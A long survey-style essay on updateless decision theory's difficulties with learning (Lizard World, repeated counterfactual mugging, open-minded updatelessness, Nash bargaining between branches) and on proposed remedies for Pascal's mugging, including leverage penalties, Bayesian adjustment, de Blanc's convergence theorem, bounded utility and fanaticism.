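Lizards could still influence an updateful agent by running copies of it in surroundings that look exactly like Earth. The agent could not rule out being one of these copies, because they would have the same evidence. If the lizards rewarded copies that never ate apples, a CDT agent that thought it might be a copy would have a reason to avoid apples. Similarly, an agent in front of transparent boxes has a reason to leave the $1,000 if it might be in the predictor's simulation. To influence a UDT agent, the lizards would only need to forecast its policy, without running any such copies.

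## Whether an agent that does not update can learn which problem it faces

Lizard World is one step in a wider argument about learning, which Demski sets out in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. It has four premises:

- Decision theorists devised UDT because it gives good answers to certain decision problems.
- A realistic agent does not start out knowing which problem it faces, so it has to learn this.
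- Learning requires a broad prior, because no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero.
- With a broad prior, UDT need not act on what the agent has learned, as in Lizard World.

If the premises are right, UDT solves counterfactual mugging only for an agent that already has the puzzle's prior. A realistic agent would instead become confident that it faces Omega by gathering evidence over time. That confidence is enough for CDT and EDT, but UDT also needs a prior free of interfering worlds. The failure is in how a UDT agent acts, since it can forecast as well as any other Bayesian.

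### One coin toss and a request every week

Demski begins with a repeated mugging. Omega tosses a coin once, it lands tails, and the agent pays $100. A week later Omega returns with the same request, based on the same toss, and says it will come back every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 for every week the agent would have given up $100 on tails.

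Judged from before the toss, each weekly payment is worth $4,950, the same as in the single mugging. (The agent can afford the payments, and it discounts later ones so that the total stays finite.) Paying in only some weeks is better than never paying but worse than always paying, so UDT pays forever. By week 100 the agent has paid $10,000 because of a toss it has known about for almost two years.

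Demski expected readers to feel that at some point this becomes foolish, but several did not. One found UDT's behaviour in the repeated version fine, and another compared that version to a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. The comparison seems right, since the agent learns nothing new after the first week and the repetition only raises the stakes. Demski later granted that the example conveys the intuition only to people who already have it, and that Lizard World is more persuasive.

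For readers who would keep paying, Demski replaces the coin with a binary digit of π, again the same one every week. The other outcome is now mathematically impossible, not just something that didn't happen. One reader who would pay every week on the coin leaned towards never paying on the digit, because a different digit would contradict other things we know. Another suggested that an agent might stop paying on day 1,000 if that is when it would have worked out the digit had Omega never appeared. Demski finds paying more compelling for a digit very far along in π than for one near the beginning.

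### Two conditions on learning

Demski then tries to define learning for such an agent. Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and let Pₙ be P₀ updated on everything the agent has observed up to step n.

- **Learning-UDT:** for every n there is a time tₙ after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₙ.
- **Eventual Learning:** at each time t the agent follows UDT with P_f(t) as its prior, where f(t) increases without limit.

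Learning-UDT covers n = 0, so the agent must eventually agree with its original prior as well as with every updated one. Apart from some early behaviour, it still follows UDT. The agent can agree with all of these priors only if they eventually recommend the same acts. In the mugging on a single toss they never do, because P₀ recommends paying every week and the prior updated on tails recommends refusing every week. No agent can therefore satisfy Learning-UDT in that problem, so the condition restricts which priors, or which worlds, UDT can cope with.

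Eventual Learning lets the agent abandon P₀. Suppose an agent always uses the beliefs it held ten weeks earlier, or its original prior during the first ten weeks. With the puzzle's usual probabilities, it would behave like this after tails:

| Agent | Same toss every week | New toss every week |
|---|---|---|
| UDT with the original prior | pays forever | pays every time |
| UDT with a ten-week lag | pays for ten weeks, then refuses | pays every time |
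| Fully updateful | never pays | never pays |

On the single toss, the agent with the lag loses $1,000 in total, and would have gained $100,000 if the coin had landed heads. When Omega tosses again each week, the agent's ten-week-old beliefs still give heads a probability of one half, so it keeps paying. It would also stop caring about Lizard World after ten weeks on Earth.

Eventual Learning does not specify how fast an agent must learn, so an agent with no lag also satisfies it. Demski wants slower learning, so that an agent facing independent tosses eventually pays Omega. He says that a fully updateful agent would also satisfy Learning-UDT, but this seems to conflict with his definition. If there is a new toss every week, Pₙ recommends paying on every toss after week n, but the updateful agent never pays.

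Demski uses Eventual Learning to show that UDT can fail to learn in a way that looks bad, but he does not claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning. It is still open whether some rich prior would let ordinary UDT satisfy Learning-UDT and also learn to pay in counterfactual muggings, though Demski credits a researcher who writes as Diffractor with some progress.

### Learning what people value

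*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) applies the problem to an AI that must learn what its designers value. The designers have narrowed human values to two hypotheses, rainbows and puppies, which they consider equally likely. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. Either outcome is worth nothing if people value the other. The AI can tell which hypothesis is true within three seconds of starting up.

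If the AI observes first and then makes whatever people value, its expected score is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95. Always making rainbows scores only 50. So UDT observes first, and being updateless does not conflict with learning values.

The result changes if each hypothesis also values what happens in the other world. Suppose that people who value puppies would want them just as much in the world where people value rainbows, and the reverse. Diffractor named such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". Always making rainbows is now worth 100 + 100 if the rainbow hypothesis is true and nothing otherwise, which averages 100:

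| Policy | Each hypothesis values only its own world | Each also values the other world |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what people value in that world | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

UDT makes rainbows everywhere, even after it has seen that people want puppies.

A utility function can depend on a world that is not real, because each world can contain facts about the other. Someone in puppy world might run a detailed simulation of rainbow world, and mathematics arguably contains descriptions of both. A person who cares about abstract patterns in the Game of Life, a simple mathematical system, wherever they occur, already has values of this kind. Beliefs alone can have the same effect, for example if an agent believes that Omega simulates rainbow world and creates or destroys puppies according to what it finds. Demski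 is unwilling to give these hypotheses zero probability, because human values may be like this.

With these payoffs, the reversal happens only if each hypothesis gives the other world nearly as much weight as its own. If the other world gets a fraction k of that weight, always making rainbows scores 50 + 50k, which is above 95 only when k is greater than 0.9. More lopsided payoffs lower this threshold. If puppies were worth 10 instead of 90, any k above 0.1 would be enough.

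A reader of *Geometric UDT* thought that making rainbows was the right answer. The reader argued that if it makes no difference under either hypothesis which world is real, there is no point in finding out, and rainbows are easier to make. Demski agrees if "half rainbows, half puppies" is the best description of what people want. But if people have definite values that they cannot yet state, always making rainbows carries a 50% chance of an avoidable catastrophe. He wants a guarantee that holds whatever the true values are, rather than a policy that maximises the designers' own estimate of expected value. The reader's argument still applies to anyone who only wants to maximise that estimate.

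### Revising the prior

Open-minded updatelessness is an attempt to keep the advantages of UDT while allowing the agent's prior to change. Macé, Clifton and Kollin developed it in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) for agents that have never thought of some possibility. When such an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it asks what prior it should have started with, judged by its present standards. It then follows the best policy under that prior, among the policies that fit what it has already done. This differs from a Bayesian update because the old prior assigned no probability to the new possibility, and so does not determine how the agent should revise that prior.

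Their example is Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare. Alice plays against a predictor that moves first but forecasts her policy. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves after it dares, and −10 if they crash. Alice expects the predictor to swerve if it forecasts that she will dare whatever it does, so she commits to daring. The predictor dares anyway, and it occurs to Alice for the first time that some predictors may be "crazy" and dare whatever they forecast.

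If her revised prior gives crazy predictors a probability c, always daring is worth −10c and swerving after a dare is worth −1, so she should swerve if c is above 1/10. If she gave the two types equal probability, daring would be worth −5 and she would swerve. She is still updateless, because c is the probability she should have assigned before the game, and she does not raise it when she sees the predictor dare. A closed-minded Alice would ignore the new idea and risk the crash.

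Being open-minded makes Alice easier to exploit. A normal predictor can dare in order to make her think of crazy predictors, and she then gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues define a second version that does not revise its policy when doing so would let it be exploited this way, but they prefer the exploitable version because its policy is best under the revised prior.

This answers only part of the learning problem. An agent that has always known the coin might land tails gains no new idea when it does, so it keeps paying Omega every week. It also keeps taking the lizards into account if it thought of them at the start. To stop, it must also be able to change its mind about how to set priors, which Macé and colleagues mention as a possibility but do not develop. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for any approach that allows some changes in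 probabilities without fully updating on evidence. That definition could include Demski's proposals, but it does not specify which changes to allow.

### Limiting how far worlds depend on each other

Another repair restricts the prior and leaves UDT unchanged. A branch is one way the world might turn out. In the repeated mugging, what the agent gets in the heads branch depends forever on what it does in the tails branch. If the prior included only problems where this kind of dependence is bounded, UDT could eventually act on what it had learned.

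The bound may not hold in reality. Demski imagines a critic objecting that designers who impose a bound without some reason to think it holds are "simply advising people to be delusional". He concedes for now that nothing rules out Lizard World or the repeated mugging, but he compares the bound to an assumption that learning theorists already make, that the environment contains no deadly traps. Nobody believes this of the real world, but without the assumption an agent may have no safe way to explore. He also suspects that limited agents might satisfy the bound automatically. The heads branch matters to the agent only because it believes that Omega's forecast matches what it would do, and a finite mind can hold only finitely many such beliefs at once.

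### Bargaining between branches

Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor both suggested to Demski that an updateless agent could choose its policy as if the branches were negotiating with each other. Instead of maximising the sum of probability times utility, the agent would use a rule for fair bargains, such as John Nash's, which maximises the product of the branches' gains over what each would have without an agreement.

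In Demski's example, the agent has $500 and Omega will ask for $100 five times, all on one toss. The fallback without an agreement is $0, so the agent maximises the product of its final wealth in the two branches:

| Payments | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
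| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then refuses. An ordinary UDT agent would pay all five times, which gives an expected final wealth of $25,250, compared with $10,400 for paying twice.

Demski calls this analysis a toy, and the answer depends heavily on the details. An agent that began with $1,000 would pay all five times under the same rule. The $0 fallback matters even more, because if the agents in both branches could walk away with their original $500, any payment would leave the agent in the tails branch worse off, and the rule would lead to never paying. As Demski says, the agent in the heads branch has nothing to offer the one in the tails branch in return, so he has to imagine the mugging as part of a larger bargain.

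*Geometric UDT* replaces the arbitrary fallback with the policy that an updateful agent would follow. In the example where each hypothesis values both worlds, that policy is to observe first, which is worth 100 if people value rainbows and 90 if they value puppies. Always making rainbows would raise the first figure to 200 and reduce the second to zero, so the rule rejects it. Any other policy that helps one hypothesis also hurts the other. The AI therefore does as well as an updateful AI on either hypothesis, at a cost of 5 points of expected value under the original prior. (Making the opposite of what people value in each world would score equally well, because these hypotheses do not care where the rainbows and puppies are.)

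We can still describe an agent that bargains this way as following UDT with different probabilities. Demski distinguishes the "honest" prior, which the agent believes, from the "fair" prior, which would justify its policy. Here the fair prior gives the rainbow hypothesis a probability of 9/19, or about 47%, instead of 50%.

The method has trouble when one hypothesis's utility function is the negative of another's. No policy can benefit both, so the product of gains can't rise above zero, even when a policy could benefit all the other hypotheses. Demski expects machine learning to produce such pairs often. He suggests that designers might limit the bargaining to a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes human values. A reader spotted another flaw, which is easier to fix. Two losses multiply to a positive number, so the rule must also exclude policies that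 leave any hypothesis worse off than the fallback.

### Whether an agent would stop itself from updating

The usual argument against updating is that an agent can foresee what it will lose by doing so. Before the toss, an agent that will update knows that it will refuse to pay Omega on tails, and that this costs it $4,950 in expectation. It therefore has a reason to rewrite itself so that it won't update. UDT's supporters hope that UDT agents would have no such reason and would choose to keep following UDT, a property researchers call "tiling".

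In 2024 Demski answered that he knew of no theorem showing that UDT tiles. He added that an agent with a broad prior would probably modify itself anyway, since a rational agent could notice UDT's trouble with learning as easily as he had. His first point is now out of date, because *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic tiling results for several versions of UDT.

Such results probably depend on at least one large assumption. A commenter on Demski's essay pointed out that an agent's decision today may correlate with different facts from its decision tomorrow. A human who programs an AI to take some action is probably deciding in a similar way to other humans, while a superintelligence that considers the same action a thousand years later may be deciding more like other superintelligences. The earlier agent could then object to letting the later one choose.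 Demski agreed that ruling this out is a big assumption, but he expects any defence of UDT to need it. UDT suits environments that respond to an agent's policy but not to how the agent arrived at it.

Macé and colleagues list reasons why even an open-minded agent might want to fix its policy permanently. Staying open-minded may take too much computation or lead to beliefs or preferences the agent does not now endorse. Other agents may also respond better to a fixed policy, for instance because it is easier to simulate and therefore more credible.

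Demski's critic has a more basic objection, that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior. If the prior recommends sacrificing something on Earth for the lizards, then by the agent's own lights that is a good reason. Demski replies that an agent can trust its later beliefs more than its present ones without knowing what they will be. Formally,

P_now(X | P_later(X) = y) = y

which means that if the agent learned its later probability for X, it would adopt it. The critic accepts this but thinks ordinary UDT can treat the later beliefs as one more observation. Demski doubts that it always can, because the present prior would need room for every way in which a set of beliefs as large as itself, or larger, might turn out.

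### Soto's trade-off

Martín Soto, whose conversations with Demski contributed to the essay, objected in its comments that no general compromise exists. Acting on information lets an agent respond to the world it is in, while ignoring it lets the agent cooperate with versions of itself that would have seen something else. For any one piece of information, such as a digit of π, the agent has to give up one benefit to get the other.

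Soto also denies that a general rule can separate safe updates from unsafe ones. Whatever rule an agent adopts, some possible being could punish it for updating under that rule. This applies even to Demski's idea of updating on which beliefs one endorses, since which beliefs one endorses is another fact about the world. For example, if Omega announced the toss at once but always waited eleven weeks before asking for money, the agent with a ten-week lag would never pay and would get nothing on heads.

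Demski replied that an agent could accept Omega's offer a finite number of times, or some fraction of the time, and so get part of both benefits. Soto answered that this only divides the problems into some where the agent updates and others where it doesn't, and leaves the trade-off in each unchanged. Demski saw no conflict between the two views.

Soto's impossibility claim looks correct, but it is less damaging than it sounds. For any rule, including full updating and never updating, someone can construct a world where agents are punished for following it, so the claim gives no special reason to reject a compromise. But the choice of compromise must then depend on what the actual world is like. Soto would therefore study which kinds of information people can usually act on safely, and which possible worlds they are willing to accept doing badly in. Demski prefers to prove results under simplifying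 assumptions, including that nobody punishes the agent for updating on the beliefs it endorses, and then check that the resulting theory behaves fairly sensibly when those assumptions fail.

### Which prior designers should give an AI

Demski asks his critic to suppose that designers know the correct human utility function, can build a working UDT agent with it, and only have to choose the prior. The critic rejects a broad prior like Solomonoff's, because the AI would sacrifice human interests for worlds that people do not believe in. The critic also rejects a prior that contains too much knowledge, because the AI would refuse bargains that people would endorse. The critic would use exactly the human prior.

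Nobody knows exactly which prior is right, so the AI would have to learn it. Suppose the designers have two candidates, A and B, and cannot tell which is right, though the AI will be able to. If A is right, a UDT agent that gives each candidate half the weight might still do something catastrophic for the sake of B. One critic concludes that the AI should update on which candidate is correct. Demski answers that people are also still working out which prior they endorse, and that this is a reason for them not to follow UDT strictly either.

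A reader objected that ordinary UDT already handles this. In the reader's example, one of two envelopes contains $100 and the other leads to a loss of $10,000, and a long computation would reveal which is which. A UDT agent does the computation and opens the right envelope, or leaves both alone if it has no time. Demski replied with the rainbows and puppies example, arguing that UDT learns without trouble in cases like the envelopes but fails when a hypothesis also concerns what happens in worlds where it is false. The reader could not see how such a hypothesis about envelopes would make sense. Demski said that his position doesn't require the hypothesis to make sense, because a broad prior contains many nonsensical hypotheses that are hard to exclude without learning.

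Designers who try to choose the correct prior also need a standard for correctness. Accuracy alone is the wrong standard, because the most accurate prior would give tails a probability of 1, and UDT would then refuse to pay. Demski tentatively suggests calling a toss fair if it belongs naturally to a sequence of tosses that seems to settle near 50-50 and has no other pattern the agent can exploit. By this standard, an agent that has watched Omega toss coins for years has grounds for using a prior of one half.

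## Pascal's mugging: how fast probability falls as the promise grows

CDT, EDT and UDT all recommend handing over the wallet in Pascal's mugging, as long as utility has no upper limit. Lizard World was mainly a problem for agents that do not update, but Pascal's mugging is also a problem for agents that do, because both kinds multiply the size of the mugger's promise by the probability that he will keep it. What they recommend depends on how that probability changes as the promise grows.

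### What the two versions assume

Bostrom's Pascal maximises expected utility, which for him is proportional to happy days and has no upper limit. The argument also needs two premises about probability:

- Pascal gives the mugger some probability p, above zero, of keeping his promise.
- This probability stays the same however much the mugger promises.

If the mugger has a fixed probability p of keeping his promise, a promise of N happy days has an expected value of pN, and Pascal gives up a wallet worth one happy day whenever N is above 1/p. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger keeps p fixed by asking how likely he is to deliver on any promise, however extravagant, before he names an amount. Pascal was more careful earlier, when they were discussing money. He gave the mugger about one chance in 1,000 of bringing him 100 livres but a much lower chance of bringing 20,000, because he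 doubted that the man had so much.

Yudkowsky's version allows the probability to fall as the promise grows. Under the universal prior, each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's weight, but a few extra symbols can make the number in a threat vastly larger. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) considers a mugger who offers to save a googol lives (10¹⁰⁰). A sceptic can answer that a full description of a being with that power would take more than 332 bits, which puts its prior probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. To give the same answer for a googolplex, which is 10 to the power of a googol, the sceptic would have to claim that the description takes more than three googol bits, and nobody can claim that. Yudkowsky thinks Bostrom's promise of 10¹⁸ happy days is too small to raise the problem he himself had in mind, because he would give a random stranger less than one chance in 10¹⁸ of having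 magic powers.

A mugger who says he will save people if paid is at least slightly more likely to save them than to kill them, and the stakes multiply that difference. The chance that paying him kills people therefore doesn't cancel the chance that it saves them, unlike in the case of the lizards and anti-lizards.

Planning ahead does not help either. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him that a gang is preying on people like him, and Pascal replies that this is good news, since each mugging brings more expected utility. If he trusts himself to update correctly, the best plan he can make in advance is to accept every offer for which p × N exceeds the price. An agent following UDT would choose the same plan.

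### The arithmetic

Let p(N) be the probability that the mugger delivers after promising N happy days. If p(N) is at most c/N for some constant c, the offer's expected value is at most c, however large N is. The following table shows the expected value, in happy days, under four assumptions about p(N).

| Probability of delivery | N = 10⁶ | N = 10¹⁸ | N = 10³⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁶, whatever the promise | 10⁻¹⁰ | 100 | 10¹⁴ |
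| 0.5/√N | 500 | 5 × 10⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 0.5/N | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5/N² | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 5 × 10⁻³¹ |

In the second row, the probability falls as the promise grows, but too slowly to protect Pascal. In the third row, where c is 0.5, he always keeps a wallet worth one happy day, but he would always hand it over if c were 2.

Pascal can reach a probability like c/N without ruling out magic from the start, if he treats the size of the promise as evidence. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the mugger is honest after he names N are

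P(honest | N) / P(liar | N) = [P(honest) / P(liar)] × [P(N | honest) / P(N | liar)]

The odds that the mugger is honest fall in proportion to 1/N only if the probability that a liar names N, relative to the probability that an honest magician does, grows in proportion to N. Ordinary experience supports the idea that this ratio grows, but provides little evidence about how fast it grows at 10¹⁸ happy days. If it stops growing at some point, a large enough promise still makes paying the mugger the option with the higher expected value.

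### Baumann's game and Gwern's linear prior

Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, compares the mugging to a game in which one player names a number n, the other names m, and the second player wins if m × 1/n is greater than 1. The second player can always win by naming a larger number. Pascal goes first when he gives a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, and the mugger wins by answering 1,000 quadrillion. Baumann thinks the probability should depend on how much the mugger promises. This is reasonable, since people rarely trust a stranger equally for every sum, but it leaves open how quickly the probability should fall as the promise grows.

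The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging*, tries to settle the rate by asking how a mugger could exploit each possibility:

- If probability falls more slowly than the promise rises, the mugger can raise his offer until the agent accepts.
- If it falls faster, he can split a large offer into many small ones. An agent that refuses to pay $20 for one huge promise may pay a penny 2,000 times for smaller promises that add up to the same total.
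- If it falls exactly in proportion, neither trick works.

An agent with a proportional prior may start with too large a constant and lose some money, but each broken promise lowers the constant until the agent stops paying, which limits its total losses.

Gwern argues for a prior on the basis of the decisions it produces. That may be a good way to design an agent, but it gives no reason to believe that large promises are false at exactly this rate. The case against a steeper fall also looks weak, because an agent that knows about all 2,000 requests can evaluate them as a single offer. An agent can learn from broken promises only if it notices them. Bostrom's Pascal would notice that his happy days had not arrived, but nobody inside our world could check whether Yudkowsky's mugger had killed people outside it.

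Gwern also looks for a justification that does not involve muggers. The number 3↑↑↑↑3 has a short description in ordinary mathematical notation but would have a very long one in other languages, and Gwern suggests that its average description across all languages might be as long as the number itself. Gwern admits that this is only an intuition. Any particular language that can express every program can also define Knuth's arrows in a fixed number of symbols, and enormous numbers then have short descriptions in that language too.

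### Hanson's leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a reason why the probability falls that doesn't depend on exploitation. If X people exist, very few of them can each be responsible for what happens to all the others. Yudkowsky allows up to ten people to share responsibility for an event, and up to ten such events to shape each person's fate. An agent picked at random then has at most a 100/X chance of being able to decide the fate of X people. Yudkowsky calls this reduction in probability the leverage penalty.

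This proposal has the best independent support of them all. The counting holds whether or not anyone ever meets a mugger, though an agent must also reason as if it were a random member of the population, much as the self-sampling assumption requires. The argument does not clearly apply to an infinite population. It also counts people, so in its simplest form it does not cover Bostrom's promise of many happy days to one man. Yudkowsky suggests counting points in a network of causes instead, which might cover it.

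A leverage penalty alone is not enough. If the probability of saving N people is exactly 1/N, paying the mugger $5 saves one life on average, which is an excellent bargain. If the agent considers infinitely many such hypotheses, each contributes one expected life, so the total is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore keeps the usual complexity penalty too. A hypothesis with a k-bit description in which the agent can save N people then has a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ/N and contributes about 2⁻ᵏ expected lives, and the total stays finite.

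The leverage penalty can make an agent too hard to convince. Suppose the mugger offers to save a googolplex of people, then tears open the sky and shows his control room. The agent would need about three googol bits of evidence to believe him, far more than any human could receive. It would also have to reject a simple, well-tested theory of dark energy if the theory implied that humanity could one day have a googolplex of descendants. Gwern objects that, by the same reasoning, our prior that humanity can do anything about global warming should be about one in hundreds of billions or trillions.

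Yudkowsky's calculation for our own universe largely answers the objection about global warming. If the roughly 100 billion people who have lived on Earth determine what happens to 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, the prior probability of being in such a position is roughly 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and a person's eyes take in far more than that in a second.

Suppose the mugger promises to save far more than a billion people, and the sky opening is a billion times more likely if he is telling the truth. Seeing it open raises the probability that he will save N people from 1/N to a billion/N, so paying him is worth a billion expected lives however large N is. The agent hands over the $5 while still almost certain that he is lying. Yudkowsky finds this suspicious, and says that if he saw the sky open, he would question the prior that had made it seem so improbable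 rather than simply update it. He called the combined penalty his best idea so far for an AI's prior, but still considered the problem wide open.

In his original post, he had already rejected the alternative of penalising hypotheses for the computing time and memory they require. That penalty would defeat the mugger, but it would also favour the theory that the galaxies are small lights painted on a backdrop.

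### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, treats the mugger's claim as a very unreliable measurement. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) starts from a normal distribution, or bell curve, for how much good one's actions do, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates that an action is worth X, with a normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. The adjusted estimate is an average of 0 and X, each weighted by one over its variance:

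(0 × 1 + X × 1/s²) / (1 + 1/s²) = X / (1 + s²)

If the estimate is 10 and its error is 1, the adjusted value is 5. Karnofsky assumes that the error in the mugger's claim is as large as the claim itself, so s = X and the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a claim of 100 about 0.01. Above X = 1, the adjusted value falls as the claim grows, so a larger promise gives less reason to pay the mugger.

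This result depends on how quickly the error grows:

| Claim X | Error stays at 1 | Error is √X | Error is X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 1.00 | 0.000001 |

If the error grows more slowly than √X, a large enough claim outweighs any price. Discounting unreliable estimates has good independent support, and Karnofsky illustrates the idea with restaurant and beer ratings. The assumption that the error grows at least as fast as the claim is plausible for a stranger in an alley, but it is what makes the mugger lose.

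The bell curve is harder to defend. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a critical essay on LessWrong, points out that a bell curve's density ten standard deviations from the mean is only about 10⁻²² of its density at the centre. A log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, falls off much more slowly. Suppose the natural logarithm of an action's value has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the logarithm of a claim about that value has an error with a standard deviation of 1. After a claim of N, the action's expected value is about 1.28 × √N, which grows without limit. If the error instead grows in proportion to the logarithm of the claim, the expected value levels off at about 1.65.

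Karnofsky acknowledges that a prior of this kind is hard to justify formally, and that he trusts his intuitions about such cases more than his framework. People can learn from experience roughly how much good their ordinary actions do, but they get almost no data from it on how common extraordinary opportunities are, which is the part of the distribution the mugger exploits.

Russell considers errors in the probability. In his simplest model, half of all muggers are honest with probability 10⁻¹⁶ and half with probability 10⁻²⁰. Pascal's guess about which kind he is facing is no better than chance, so whatever he guesses, the average probability is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Each mugger promises enough to make the offer worth 1.5 happy days by Pascal's own estimate. If Pascal guesses the higher probability, the offer is worth 0.75 days on average and he should plan to refuse. If he guesses the lower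 one, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much, so the offer is worth about 7,500 days on average and he should plan to accept. He therefore refuses the muggers who seem more honest and pays the others. Allowing for mistakes changes how much the mugger must promise, but a large enough promise still justifies paying.

### De Blanc's theorem

For an agent with the universal prior and unbounded utility, the trouble begins before any mugger appears. Peter de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proved that the expected utility of every policy is then infinite or undefined. His theorem has two main assumptions:

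- The prior gives every computable environment a probability above zero, and a computer can calculate a lower limit for that probability from the environment's description.
- Utility depends on what the agent perceives, and a computer can find perceptions that guarantee a utility above any level one chooses.

The proof uses a function B(n), the largest number printed by any of the first n programs on a list, ignoring programs that never stop. B(n) is larger than any given function a computer can calculate for infinitely many values of n. De Blanc then constructs a sequence of environments that agree with everything the agent has seen so far, where the nth environment afterwards gives the agent perceptions with a utility of at least B(n). A computer can calculate a lower limit on each environment's probability, so B(n) is larger than 1 divided by that limit infinitely often. In each of those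 cases, the probability times the utility is at least 1, and a sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge to a finite value.

More evidence doesn't help, because these environments fit whatever the agent has observed. They reward the agent whatever it does, but others that are just as easy to describe reward it only if it hands over its wallet, or only if it refuses. The agent therefore can't ignore such environments when comparing two acts.

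A broad prior therefore makes the problem worse. Using Bostrom's stipulated probability, Pascal can at least calculate that paying has an expected gain of almost 100 happy days. But under the universal prior, if utility is unbounded in both directions, every policy's expected utility is undefined, so he cannot compare paying with refusing.

De Blanc lists four ways to avoid the problem: a utility function that does not depend only on perceptions, one that no computer can calculate, a smaller set of hypotheses, or bounded utility. His earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), shows in a similar setting that expected utilities converge for a computable utility function if and only if it is bounded.

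The theorem doesn't apply to the combined leverage and complexity penalty, because the penalty violates the assumption about lower limits. An environment in which the agent can affect B(n) people gets a probability below 1/B(n), and no computer can calculate a lower limit that falls so fast. The penalty also weakens the guarantee that made the universal prior attractive for forecasting. Without the leverage penalty, the learner's extra loss with a 100-bit hypothesis was at most 100 bits. The leverage penalty adds log₂ N bits to that limit, which is about 266 bits for 10⁸⁰ people and more than three googol bits for a googolplex.

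### Bounded utility

If utility can never exceed some maximum M, the mugger's offer is worth at most pM. With Pascal's probability p of 10⁻¹⁶ and a maximum of 20 billion happy days, that is two millionths of a happy day, so Pascal keeps his wallet. Bounding utility also makes expected utilities converge under any prior, which makes it the simplest of de Blanc's remedies.

It does not guarantee that a best policy exists. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to general utility functions and finds that some have no optimal policy. For example, suppose first pressing a button at step t is worth 1 − 1/t, and never pressing it is worth 0. The agent should press it eventually, but waiting one more step is always better. The paper rules out such cases by requiring a form of continuity.

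Gwern objects that an immortal agent might reach its maximum utility and then have no reason to do anything, and that nobody knows where to set the maximum for an agent whose lifespan or abilities might grow. A utility function that approaches its maximum without reaching it avoids the first problem, but it makes the agent extremely cautious when things are going well. An agent at 99.9999% of its maximum would turn down any gain, however large, if it came with a two-in-a-million risk of losing everything.

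### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another remedy is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. Gwern's example is a friend who ignores chances of 1 in 20 or less. You offer him a bet on a 20-sided die: you pay him a penny if it lands on 1 to 19, and he pays you an enormous sum if it lands on 20. He accepts, and sooner or later he loses everything he owns. If his threshold is lower, the same bet works with a die that has more sides. Which chances he ignores also depends on how finely the possibilities are divided, since each ticket in a large enough lottery has a chance of winning below the threshold.

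In *Bounding the Long Tail*, an undated preprint about AI agents, Razdan recommends a threshold equal to the probability that the agent's own reasoning has failed, perhaps 10⁻¹⁰. He argues that a malfunction would always explain the evidence better than any hypothesis below the threshold, so no evidence could raise such a hypothesis above it. This cannot be right in general. Any particular sequence of 34 coin tosses has a prior probability below 10⁻¹⁰, yet someone who watches the tosses can be confident of the sequence. A malfunction could have produced billions of other sequences just as easily, so it does not explain this one well.

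Razdan warns that muggers could manipulate autonomous systems that strictly maximise expected utility. He leaves experiments with different thresholds to future work, so the preprint contains no evidence on how actual AI systems respond to such offers.

### Fanaticism

Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects, not just expected utility, must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of something enormously better. A timid theory can recommend passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory can rank one option above a second, and the second above a third, without ranking the first above the third.

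Suppose someone is certain to get one happy year and is offered a series of trades. Each trade lowers the probability of the reward by 1% of its current value but makes the reward a million times larger, so each looks like an improvement. After 3,666 trades, the chance of getting anything is below one in 10 quadrillion. If they accept every trade and believe that "better than" is transitive, they must prefer this gamble to the certain year. If they refuse at some point, they turn down a millionfold gain because of a 1% fall in its probability, and may have to refuse even a much larger gain. Bounded utility and probability thresholds both lead to refusals of this kind.

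Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that avoiding recklessness, which he calls fanaticism, has worse consequences than accepting it. One consequence of avoiding it is that a ranking of options may depend on remote events that the choice cannot affect. If the value of total happiness levels off, for instance, a donor may need to know how happy people were in ancient Egypt before choosing between a safe charity and a risky one. Wilkinson's arguments make it harder to dismiss the mugger on the grounds that paying seems absurd. But they do not help an agent with the universal prior and unbounded utility to choose, because de Blanc's theorem shows that it has no finite expected values to compare.

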